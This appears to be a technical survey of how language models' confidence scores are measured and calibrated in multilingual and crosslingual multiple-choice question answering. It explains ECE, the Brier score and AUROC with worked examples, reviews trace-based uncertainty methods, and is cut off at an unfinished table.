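# Uncertainty estimation from model reasoning in multilingual and crosslingual multiple-choice question answering

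## What does it mean for a model's confidence to be reliable?

A *confidence score* is a number attached to a large language model's answer and meant to reflect the probability that the answer is correct. An *uncertainty estimate* carries the same information reversed, so a confidence of 0.9 is an uncertainty of 0.1. Uncertainty estimation is the branch of machine learning that computes these numbers and checks them against the facts. The numbers are useful because models make mistakes and people can't check every answer. With a good score, a clinic could send the doubtful answers to a doctor and accept the rest.

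A model can be accurate and still give useless confidence scores, and developers seldom publish anything about this. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy. Existing research has mostly focused on English, as Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning*.

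That could do harm in other languages, where confidence seems to fall less than accuracy. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 models on the same items in English and 13 other languages. Outside English, accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points on average and confidence by only 1.8. Those models return a probability for each option without writing any reasoning, so the result only suggests that reasoning models might have the same problem.

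### One question in two languages

In multiple-choice question answering with reasoning, the model reads a question with a fixed set of options, writes some text in which it works the problem through, and picks an option. The text between the question and the final answer is the *reasoning trace*. Some method then attaches a score. Here is an invented question, with invented scores:

| Question and options | Reasoning trace | Answer | Confidence |
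|---|---|---|---|
| Which gas do plants take from the air to make sugar? (A) oxygen (B) carbon dioxide (C) nitrogen (D) hydrogen | Plants use sunlight, water and carbon dioxide to make sugar, and they give off oxygen. | B | 0.92 |
| Mimea huchukua gesi gani kutoka hewani ili kutengeneza sukari? (A) oksijeni (B) kaboni dioksidi (C) nitrojeni (D) hidrojeni | Mimea hutumia mwanga wa jua, maji na kaboni dioksidi kutengeneza sukari, na hutoa oksijeni. | B | 0.70 |
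| The same question and options in Swahili | Plants use sunlight, water and carbon dioxide to make sugar, and they give off oxygen. | B | 0.85 |

Swahili is a *low-resource language*, meaning that models have seen much less text in it during training than in a high-resource language such as English or Spanish. In the *multilingual* setting, the model works in many languages and reasons in the language of each question, so a Swahili question has a Swahili trace. In the *crosslingual* setting, the model reasons in a different language from the question, as when a Swahili question has an English trace.

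Separating the language a model reads from the language it writes helps identify what goes wrong. Moving from an all-English exchange to an all-Swahili one changes both. If the question stays in Swahili and only the reasoning trace switches to English, any improvement in the scores means the problem was with writing in Swahili. Alfarano and colleagues ran this kind of comparison over 22 languages.

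Many models end up in the crosslingual setting by default. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, tested Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b in ten languages and found that the traces were predominantly in English whatever the question language. Getting a Swahili trace usually requires an instruction or special training. *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) contains a Swahili prompt with the words "Fikiri hatua kwa hatua" ("think step by step"). Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Show Your Work in Swahili*, trained models with a combined reward for correct answers and for Swahili reasoning worded similarly to a reference solution.

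The tone of a model's final answer cannot replace a confidence score, because the answer may omit uncertainty expressed in the reasoning. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) describes a reasoning trace that expresses uncertainty about the meaning of the Swahili wording and tries several readings, followed by a final response that shows none of that uncertainty.

### Why researchers use multiple choice

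Every measure of reliability needs a confidence score for each answer and a label for whether the answer was correct. Multiple-choice questions make the label easy to produce. For example, *Uhura* (2024), a benchmark in African languages, includes a Swahili question about what happens if you fly the American flag at night. OpenAI's o1-preview chose B (doing so disrespects the flag), but the answer key has C (nothing happens). A grader who can't read Swahili can still mark this answer wrong by comparing the two letters.

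Researchers often use another language model to judge whether free-text answers are correct. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) checked such a judge against human reviewers in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*. The answers came from ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on MMMLU, a professionally translated set of exam questions. On the reviewed sample, the judge marked 66.0% of the answers correct, while the reviewers marked 37.9% correct. Matching the chosen letter to the answer key agreed with the reviewers' reading of the chosen option 98.1% of the time. The judge's errors also varied by language. The accuracy gap between English and Hindi questions was 0.038 by the judge's labels and 0.198 by letter matching, so relying on the judge would have hidden most of this gap.

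Fixed options also make it clear what the confidence refers to, because it can simply be the probability the model assigns to the option it picked. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one of two reasons for choosing the format, the other being unambiguous labels. Translators can also put the same question and options into every language, which makes the comparison between languages direct. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (Mitra and Agrawal, 2026) makes this point about its own design.

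Models can answer multiple-choice questions correctly by guessing. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, and it is then labeled correct just like an answer the model knew. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its accuracy is then $k + (1-k)/4$, so a model with 40% accuracy knows the answer to only 20% of the questions, and half of its correct answers are lucky guesses. This calculation is a simplification, since real models can often rule out an option or two.

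Yeom and colleagues found something similar in their review. Letter matching marked 13.7 percentage points more of the MMMLU answers correct than the reviewers did, mainly because the reviewers failed answers that had the right option but a wrong justification. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) object to the multiple-choice format more broadly because it is unlike the way people use these models, and they kept only the exam questions that they could ask without the options. The objection is fair, but it led them back to using models as judges. They used GPT-4.1 models, which matched human labels on 90.3% of a sample.

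### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence can be reliable in two ways. *Calibration* means that confidence matches accuracy, so about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. *Discrimination* is how well the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Halving a set of calibrated scores would leave the ranking unchanged but make the model underconfident. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes the difference as that between knowing the average error rate and knowing which answers are wrong.

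The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Sort the $N$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence, $B_1$ to $B_M$. In each bin, take the gap between the share of correct answers and the average score, then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

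Zero is perfect. The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the score $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and again lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

For discrimination the standard measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Nobody needs the curve to understand the number. Draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random; AUROC is the probability that the correct one has the higher score, with ties counting half:

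$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^{+} = s^{-})$$

Here $s^{+}$ is the score of the correct answer and $s^{-}$ is the score of the incorrect one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that the correct answer of the pair has the higher confidence. A coin flip gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

An example shows how much calibration and discrimination can differ. A model answers ten questions in each of two languages, X and Y. In each language, it assigns a confidence of 0.9 to five answers and 0.6 to the other five.

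| | Language X | Language Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among the five scored 0.9 | 4 | 3 |
| Correct among the five scored 0.6 | 3 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Average confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.325 |
| AUROC | 13/21, about 0.62 | 17/24, about 0.71 |

Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps between confidence and accuracy. In X, the answers scored 0.9 are right 80% of the time, a gap of 0.1, and those scored 0.6 are right 60% of the time, a gap of zero, so the ECE is 0.05. In Y, the gaps are 0.3 and 0.4, so the ECE is 0.35.

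At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer adds 0.01 to the Brier total and an incorrect one adds 0.81. At 0.6, they add 0.16 and 0.36. The totals are 2.05 in X and 3.25 in Y, and dividing by ten gives Brier scores of 0.205 and 0.325.

AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer has the higher score, counting ties as half. X has seven correct and three incorrect answers, which make 21 pairs. The correct answer scores higher in 8 of them and ties in 10, so X's AUROC is (8 + 5)/21 = 13/21. Y has four correct and six incorrect answers, which make 24 pairs. The correct answer scores higher in 12 of them and ties in 10, so Y's AUROC is (12 + 5)/24 = 17/24.

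So the scores in Y are far too high, but they are still the better guide to which answers to distrust. They can also be corrected. Relabelling 0.9 as 0.6 and 0.6 as 0.2 in Y reduces the ECE to zero and leaves the AUROC unchanged. In X, no relabelling that keeps the scores in order and merges none of them will raise the AUROC, because the scores don't contain the information needed to raise it.

The Brier score responds to both properties, and *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) warns that it isolates neither. When the scores take only a few values, as here, one can take it apart exactly. Write $a$ for overall accuracy and $w_m$ for the share of answers in bin $m$:

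$$\mathrm{BS} = a(1-a)\; -\; \sum_m w_m\,(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - a)^2\; +\; \sum_m w_m\,(\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m))^2$$

The first term depends only on accuracy. The second, which is subtracted, is credit for separating good answers from bad, and the third is a penalty for miscalibration. X comes to 0.21 − 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.205, and Y to 0.24 − 0.04 + 0.125 = 0.325. Y gets four times as much credit as X, but its miscalibration penalty is about three times as large as that credit.

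### How a low calibration error can mislead

If we replace every confidence score in X with 0.7, X's average accuracy, the ECE falls from 0.05 to zero. But the AUROC becomes exactly 0.5 because every answer has the same score, so the scores no longer help to identify mistakes. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, makes the same substitution to show that one can perfect the ECE while destroying all information about individual cases. On new questions, the ECE would stay near zero but not exactly zero, since accuracy varies from sample to sample.

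*The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) adds a case that is in some ways worse, in which a model has 50% accuracy and every correct answer gets a score of 0.75 and every incorrect one 0.25. The scores rank the answers perfectly, so accepting only those above 0.5 would exclude every error. Yet their ECE is 0.25, while giving every answer a score of 0.5 would result in an ECE of zero.

A trivial baseline can also beat a trained classifier on ECE in published results. Kyriakou and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal states of Qwen3 8B to predict whether the model's answers to open questions were correct. In French, the training language, the best version of the classifier had an AUROC of 0.82 and an ECE of 0.12. A baseline that used only the accuracy on the training data had a lower average ECE across languages, 0.04, but an AUROC of 0.50.

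The Brier score is harder to game because it is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. In X, the original scores have a slightly lower, and therefore better, Brier score (0.205) than the constant (0.21). But the Brier score can mislead when comparing languages with different accuracy. A model that guesses blindly among four options and always reports 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.1875, better than X or Y, because its failures are so predictable.

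The ECE also has more technical problems. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that nearly empty bins make the estimate erratic, and that the ECE shrinks as the test set grows, even if the model's true calibration stays the same. A language can therefore look worse calibrated just because it has fewer test questions. The ECE can also jump when scores barely change, which *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) shows with two cases, one always negative and the other always positive. If both are scored 0.5, calibration is perfect, but if the scores move to 0.49 and 0.51, an ECE that treats each score value separately rises from 0 to 0.49. Binning softens such jumps but makes the result depend on where the bin edges fall. Zhou and colleagues use 10 bins and Du and colleagues use 15, so their ECE values are not directly comparable.

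AUROC can also mislead in this setting, because guessing limits how high it can go. No confidence score can rank lucky guesses above unlucky ones better than chance. When the earlier model that either knows or guesses has an accuracy of 40%, half of its correct answers are guesses, so even a score that separated knowledge from guesswork perfectly would reach an AUROC of only 0.75. At an accuracy of 70%, the maximum is about 0.93.

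Zhou and colleagues' results for LLaMA3 on MMMLU show why any comparison of confidence between languages needs to include accuracy, whether it uses ECE or AUROC. The model answered 27.4% of questions correctly in Yoruba, hardly better than guessing, and 52.0% in Spanish. Its ECE was much lower in Yoruba (0.08) than in Spanish (0.18), so judging by ECE alone, one would trust its confidence more in Yoruba. Judging by AUROC, one would trust it more in Spanish (0.72) than in Yoruba (0.58). But at the Yoruba accuracy, a model that either knows an answer or guesses at random could reach an AUROC of only about 0.56, and ruling out some options would explain the small excess. The low AUROC in Yoruba is therefore probably due more to the model's lack of knowledge than to its misjudging its own answers.

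### Which measure for which use

Calibration matters most when a person will read the model's confidence or a rule will use it to calculate an expected loss. The healthcare primer makes this point for probabilities that clinicians see or that trigger the next step in care. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports that one model, JEV, gave 877 answers a probability of at least 0.90, with a mean of 0.982, and 98.3% of them were correct. Another model, Solar Decide Flash, was wrong on 12.8% of the answers it scored at 0.90 or more, so a doctor used to JEV's probabilities would trust Solar Decide Flash's high scores too much.

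If the scores only decide which answers a human checks first, only discrimination matters, because a reviewer with time for the lowest-scoring tenth of answers needs only their order. AUROC is also the natural choice for comparing methods whose scores are on different scales. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it because the confidence that models state in words is often on the wrong scale, and agreement among a handful of repeated answers can take only a few values.

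An AUROC that sounds respectable can still mean discarding many correct answers to reduce errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* gives 0.70 to 0.85 as the usual AUROC range for factual questions. In its simulation at 0.71, the same value as for language Y, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers.

A system that answers only when its confidence exceeds a fixed threshold needs scores that distinguish correct from incorrect answers within each language and mean the same thing across languages. Du and colleagues chose a threshold for each model at which 95% of the accepted answers in English were correct. At the same thresholds, only 90.0% of the accepted answers in Tamil were correct. Confidence had fallen less than accuracy, and the scores also ranked answers less well, with AUROC falling from 0.895 to 0.853. ECE would have captured only the first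 of these problems, and AUROC only the second.

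## How can confidence be computed from the probabilities along a reasoning trace?

A language model writes one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The simplest confidence score is the *answer-token probability*, which is the probability the model gave to the letter of its chosen option when it wrote that letter. If the model writes out the option's text instead, the score is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, which shrinks as the text gets longer. Using letters avoids this problem, which helps when comparing languages, since the same option may take more tokens in Swahili than in English.

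After a reasoning trace, this probability depends on what the model has just written as well as on the question. If the trace ends with "so the gas must be carbon dioxide, which is option B", the model gives B a probability close to 1 whether or not the reasoning is right, because the trace has already named B as the answer.

A better measure of confidence is how likely the model is to answer B given only the question. The model could have written many different traces, so this probability is a sum over all of them:

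$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_{\text{traces}} P(\text{trace} \mid \text{question}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \text{trace})$$

Suppose 60% of a model's traces for a question lead to B and give B a probability of 0.98, while the other 40% lead to C and give B a probability of 0.01. Averaged over the traces, the probability of B is 0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.592. But a single run that leads to B gives a confidence of 0.98, which doesn't show that the model could easily have answered C.

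The 0.59 is the probability that the model answers B, which may differ from the probability that B is correct. If a model has learned a common misconception, nearly all of its traces might lead to the same wrong answer, and the sum for that answer would be close to 1.

*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) defines confidence as this sum and explains why it can't be computed exactly. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>400</sup> possible traces of just 100 tokens. Sampling several traces gives an estimate, but each extra trace takes as much computation as the first, so there is interest in methods that need only one.

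### What reasoning does to the answer's probability

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, measured how much a reasoning trace changes the answer-token probability. They tested seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o, on the more than 15,000 questions in MMLU, the English original of MMMLU. One prompt asked for only the letter, and the other asked for at least three steps of reasoning first. With reasoning, accuracy rose, and the average probability of the chosen option rose in all seven models. This probability rose for both correct and incorrect answers, but more for incorrect ones.

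Part of that difference may be a ceiling effect, because the correct answers already had higher probabilities and so had less room to rise. But the probability also rose on questions that a model got wrong with both prompts. In subjects that need little reasoning, such as history and moral disputes, accuracy hardly changed or even fell, while confidence in wrong answers rose considerably.

Higher confidence in wrong answers is bad for calibration, but it need not affect discrimination. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested discrimination directly in models that take images as well as text. Their main measure, the prediction rejection ratio, shows how fast the error rate falls as one discards the least confident answers. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. These are their results for the answer-token probability in Qwen3-VL-8B:

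| | No reasoning | Reasoning when prompted | Version trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista: accuracy | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| MathVista: rejection ratio | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision: accuracy | 38.1% | 46.0% | 56.6% |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision: rejection ratio | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 |

On MathVista, a set of visual maths problems, the version trained to reason was the most accurate, but its answer-token probabilities ranked its answers hardly better than chance. The ranking degraded much less on MMMU-Pro-Vision, which has expert-level multiple-choice questions. Answer-token probability may therefore still be useful after reasoning, especially in the multiple-choice setting.

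Welch and colleagues attribute the damage to *implicit answer conditioning*. As the trace converges on a conclusion, the final answer becomes more predictable, so the answer-token probability measures agreement with the trace instead of the chance of being correct. They ruled out trace length as the cause, because longer traces had lower confidence. The answer-token probability was higher when the trace mentioned the eventual answer more often, even among wrong answers.

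They also tested the explanation by editing traces. In 3,900 cases from OK-VQA, a set of open questions about images, they masked every mention of the predicted answer in the trace and recomputed that answer's probability. The rejection ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 that the model had without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. This is good evidence that mentions of the answer cause much of the problem on those questions. The evidence was less clear on MathVista, where random masking made the ranking much worse, perhaps because it removed numbers that the solution needed.

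### What a single trace can still reveal

In the earlier example, the answer-token probability misses the 40% of traces that lead to C, but probabilities from earlier in the trace might reflect them. Suppose all the traces begin the same way and split at one token, where the model writes "absorb" with probability 0.6 and "release" with probability 0.4. By the end of an "absorb" trace the answer seems certain, but the earlier probabilities still include the 0.6. Multiplying it by the answer token's probability of 0.98 gives 0.588, which is close to the right result.

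A low token probability is hard to interpret because it can reflect either doubt about the answer or just several ways to word the same thing. For example, a model might give "so" and "therefore" similar probabilities at the start of a sentence and reach the same answer with either. Most of the methods below are attempts to separate these two cases.

### Averages over the trace, and the effect of length

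The most basic approach makes no attempt to separate them and uses every token. Multiplying all the probabilities gives the joint probability of the whole response, which depends heavily on length. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a response of 100 tokens has a joint probability of 0.37, and one of 1,000 tokens has a joint probability of about 0.00004. The usual remedy is to average the logarithms of the probabilities over the $T$ tokens of the trace:

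$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t)$$

This gives the same value for both responses. An alternative is to average the *entropy* at each position, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all the possible next tokens $v$:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Both averages need token probabilities, and entropy needs the full distribution at each step, which many commercial services don't provide.

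The joint probability can seem better than it is because wrong answers tend to have longer traces. Li and colleagues compared it with the average token probability in nine models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the joint probability had an AUROC of 0.79 and the average token probability 0.69. The gap shrank where correct and incorrect responses had similar lengths. The joint probability was also useless as an estimate of the probability of being correct, since nearly all of its values were close to zero.

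In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of length more directly. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small 1.1 on four benchmarks, including the multiple-choice sets MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. Treating shorter outputs as more trustworthy gave an average AUROC of 0.686, higher than several established methods. They then sorted the outputs into ten groups by length and computed AUROC within each group, so that they compared each answer only with answers of similar length. The AUROC of length fell to 0.524, almost chance. That of TokUR, a method that runs the model five times with small changes to its weights, fell from 0.696 to 0.602. The AUROCs of average log-probability and average entropy fell by less than 0.02, to about 0.65 and 0.66.

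The length of a reasoning trace is a useful clue to difficulty, but anyone can count tokens without access to the model's probabilities, so a method that mostly measures length adds little. Comparing traces of similar length shows how much the method adds beyond length.

Length is a bigger problem when comparing languages. Tokenizers usually split Swahili text into more tokens than equivalent English text, so a total over the trace could make Swahili answers look less certain even when the reasoning is equivalent. Averaging might not solve this, because the later tokens in a long word are often easy to predict from the first and could raise the average probability without making the answer more reliable.

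### Selecting the tokens that matter

Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *CoT-UQ*, have the model itself pick out the important parts of its trace. The model first reasons in numbered steps. It then extracts keywords from each step and rates how important each one was for the final answer, from 1 to 10. A keyword's probability $p_k$ is the mean or the minimum of the probabilities of its tokens, and the confidence is the average over keywords, weighted by the importance ratings $t_k$:

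$$c = \frac{\sum_k t_k\, p_k}{\sum_k t_k}$$

If three keywords have probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 1.0 and ratings of 5, 10 and 5, the confidence is their weighted average, 13.5/20 = 0.675. The unweighted average would be 0.77. In the paper's illustration, a model wrongly names The Dream Academy as the larger of two bands and gives every token of the name a probability of 1.0. But the member counts it compares in the trace, 4 and 6, have probabilities of only 0.1 and 0.05, so the method reduces the confidence to 0.30.

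Zhang and Zhang tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B, using five English datasets of maths and factual questions, none of them multiple-choice. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the mean probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.53, and the keyword version had 0.64. The largest gain was from 0.51 to 0.68, for Llama 2 13B on questions that combine several facts. These are real improvements over a very weak baseline, but they did not compare answers with traces of similar length. The method also depends on the model choosing and rating its keywords well, which it may do less reliably in a low-resource language.

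Li and colleagues select tokens from the model's *attention weights* instead. These are numbers that determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model computes the next one. Their method, UQAC, works backward from the answer:

1. For each token of the answer, take the attention weights on all earlier tokens. Reduce the weights on the ten nearest tokens, which are often high regardless of meaning, and keep the 16 sets of weights that are most concentrated on a few tokens.
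2. Select up to three tokens with the highest total weight, then repeat the process from those tokens until it finds no new ones in the trace. The result is the "attention chain".
3. Keep at most ten tokens from the chain, choosing those whose internal representations are most similar to those of the answer.
4. Compute the joint probability of these tokens and the answer. Then replace one token at a time with each alternative that had a probability above 0.01, and add the joint probabilities of those versions.

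The last step is a small-scale sum over traces, using about seven versions on average. The method can detect the split between "absorb" and "release" if it occurs at one of the selected tokens, but probably not if many small choices separate the traces that lead to B from those that lead to C.

UQAC needs attention weights as well as probabilities, so it works only on open models. Across the nine models, it had a much lower ECE than the answer-token probability, with 0.34 instead of 0.48 on GSM8K, 0.26 instead of 0.44 on MATH, and 0.24 instead of 0.38 on BBH, a mixed set of reasoning tasks. But its AUROC was almost the same on GSM8K and BBH, and was lower on MATH, at 0.70 instead of 0.74.

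Lowering all the scores would also produce that pattern. Li and colleagues balanced their test data so that half of the answers were correct, which makes scores close to 1 about 0.5 too high on average. Multiplying in up to ten more probabilities lowers these scores. The results therefore show that UQAC is less overconfident, but give little reason to think it is better at finding mistakes.

### Combining confidence step by step

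Selecting tokens ignores their order, although a doubtful early step can undermine everything that follows. Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, divide the trace into steps and carry a running confidence from each step to the next. Within a step, they compute how strongly each token relates to the tokens of the neighboring step, drop the weak connections and average the remaining token probabilities to get a step confidence $q_i$. They then update the running confidence $p_i$, starting from $p_1 = q_1$:

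$$p_i = \delta q_i + (1-\delta)\,p_{i-1}$$

Here $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the current step. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.4 and four steps have confidences of 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.95. The running confidence starts at 0.9, then becomes 0.66, 0.756 and 0.834. The result is below the last step's 0.95, partly because of the low confidence at the second step.

But the effect fades quickly. A step ten steps before the end has a weight of $\delta(1-\delta)^{10}$ in the final score, which is 0.2% for $\delta = 0.4$ and 2% for $\delta = 0.2$. The best values of $\delta$ were typically between 0.2 and 0.6. An early mistake in a long trace would therefore have almost no effect on the final score, though this is the problem the method is meant to solve.

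The reported calibration is nevertheless good. Mao and Venkat tested Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B on maths questions from the Gaokao, the Chinese university entrance exam, and on CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect. On the Gaokao questions, their method had an ECE of 3.6% for Qwen3-8B and 5.1% for Gemma3-12B, compared with about 19% for the probability of the final answer. On CLadder, UQAC had a slightly lower ECE than their method for Gemma3-12B (10.1% against 11.0%). They report no AUROC, so it is unclear whether the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

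Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues (2025), in *Temporalizing Confidence*, also give each step a confidence, but then check whether the confidences change from step to step as they should in sound reasoning. Some versions of the method first smooth the sequence, for example by capping each step's confidence at the lowest earlier one plus a small amount. The method then applies a rule written in Signal Temporal Logic, a notation engineers use for requirements on signals that change over time. The final score is the margin by which the sequence satisfies the rule, or zero if the sequence breaks the rule. They tested Qwen-7B on 432 multiple-choice maths questions from the Gaokao and two rewrites of each by OpenAI's o1, for a total of 1,296 questions.

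One rule requires confidence to exceed a threshold $\tau$ at some step, and its score is the margin $\max_t c_t - \tau$. If the highest confidence is 0.9 and $\tau$ is 0.5, the score is 0.4. Another rule requires that confidence never drop by more than $\epsilon$ from one step to the next, and its score is the margin $\min_t (c_t - c_{t-1}) + \epsilon$. Without smoothing, this second score depends only on changes in confidence, so a trace with a confidence of 0.3 at every step and a trace with 0.9 at every step both score $\epsilon$.

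The lowest ECE in the study, 0.056, came from that second rule, with smoothing and with step confidences based on the consistency of the solution. The same version had a Brier score of 0.253 according to the paper's table, though the text gives 0.056. Always reporting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25 at any accuracy, so this version did slightly worse than that baseline. Its low ECE is probably due largely to the thresholds, which Mao and colleagues tuned on separate data with known answers.

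When step confidences were based on token probabilities, temporal rules did not clearly improve on a smoothed average over the steps. The smoothed average had an ECE of 0.107 and a Brier score of 0.218, while the best ECE with a temporal rule was 0.114 and the best Brier score was 0.218.

### Learning from the course of uncertainty

A fixed rule about how confidence should develop might be wrong, but the pattern can be learned from examples instead. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) computes three kinds of uncertainty at every token. The first is the entropy, the second is $p(1-p)$ for the chosen token, which is highest at $p = 0.5$, and the third is based on how much the probability would change if the model's parameters changed slightly. Each is computed for both the next token and the eventual answer, which gives six curves per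 trace.

Five numbers summarize each curve: its average in the early, middle and late parts of the trace, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line. Across all the curves, this gives 30 numbers, called the *uncertainty trace profile*. A simple classifier, trained on traces whose answers are known to be right or wrong, then uses the profile to predict whether an answer is correct.

On GSM8K, a logistic regression on the profiles had AUROCs from 0.73 to 0.81 for five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, with the highest (0.807) for Qwen 2.5 0.5B. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems, AUROCs ranged from 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B to almost chance (0.52) for the same Qwen model. A profile that works well on one kind of question can therefore fail on another, even after training on the second kind.

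Profiles from only the first 300 tokens reached an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K, which could let a system stop and restart a bad trace before generating all of it. This also suggests that the result doesn't depend entirely on the trace's total length, which is still unknown after 300 tokens unless the trace has already ended.

Grünefeld and colleagues are less clear about the pattern. In the abstract, they report that uncertainty falls more steeply in correct traces, but in the discussion they associate a steeper fall with incorrect ones. The detailed results mostly support the abstract. On most measures, incorrect traces also had higher uncertainty throughout. Classifiers that used only one kind of uncertainty, such as entropy, had AUROCs of up to 0.78, so one could skip the compute-heavy third kind and lose little accuracy in telling correct traces from incorrect ones. The labels are harder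 to do without, and a classifier trained on English traces might not work on Swahili ones.

Braun and colleagues propose U-Space, a method that needs no labels. It measures whether the model's *internal states*, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token on the way to its output, resemble those associated with words of doubt. Zhou and colleagues instead read the probabilities of the options from intermediate layers.

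The method starts with lists of words for four kinds of doubt (ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty) and matching words for certainty. For each word, it estimates the direction in which a state two-thirds of the way through the network would have to move to make the model more likely to write that word. Subtracting the average certainty direction from the average doubt direction leaves one direction for each kind of doubt. The method then takes the state at the end of the trace and computes a number $A$ for how far it leans toward any of the four. The uncertainty score is that number times the average entropy over the trace:

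$$S = A \times \bar{H}$$

The state at the end follows the entire trace, so it could reflect uncertainty from much earlier. The directions also seem to influence the model's behavior. When Braun and colleagues shifted internal states along them, models hesitated even on simple questions.

Across the three models and four benchmarks, the score had an average AUROC of 0.711, which fell to about 0.69 among answers of similar length. In that stricter comparison, it beat every other method tested on each model, with 0.684 for Gemma 4, 0.710 for Qwen3.5 and 0.683 for Magistral. Average entropy alone had 0.661, 0.689 and 0.626. Looking inside the model therefore helped, but only by about 0.02 for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. With an AUROC near 0.7, many mistakes still get low uncertainty scores. The score would also need a further step to convert it into a probability.

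The evidence for each approach covers little of the multilingual multiple-choice setting:

| Approach | What it needs from the model | Multiple-choice data | Non-English data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability or entropy | Token probabilities | MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA, parts of BBH | None |
| CoT-UQ | Token probabilities and extra prompts | None | None |
| UQAC | Token probabilities, attention weights and internal states | Parts of BBH | None |
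| Recurrent Confidence Chain | Token probabilities and internal representations | Yes/no questions in CLadder | Gaokao maths, language not stated |
| Temporal logic | A confidence for each step | All Gaokao questions | Gaokao maths, language unclear |
| Uncertainty trace profiles | Token probabilities, gradients and labeled traces | True/false questions in ProntoQA | None |
| U-Space | Token probabilities and internal states | MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA | None |

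The Gaokao questions were originally in Chinese, but Mao and Venkat do not say in which language the models saw them. Mao and colleagues rewrote some questions by translating them into a language such as French and then "back to English", so at least part of that test was probably in English. Neither study ran the same questions in two languages, so even if the models read and reasoned in Chinese, the results would not show whether the scores are as reliable in Chinese as in English. Chinese is also a high-resource language, so the results would not show how reliable the scores are in low-resource languages.

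## Can a model that has reasoned say how likely it is to be right?

One can ask a model how likely its answer is to be right, even when the service hides its token probabilities. The number or phrase the model writes in reply is its *stated confidence*, which most papers call verbalized confidence.

*P(True)* is a similar method. It presents the model with a question and a proposed answer and asks whether that answer is correct. The score is the probability the model gives to the word "true", so this method does need token probabilities. Here are sample prompts for the question about plants, with invented replies:

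| Method | Prompt, after the question and options | Reply | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
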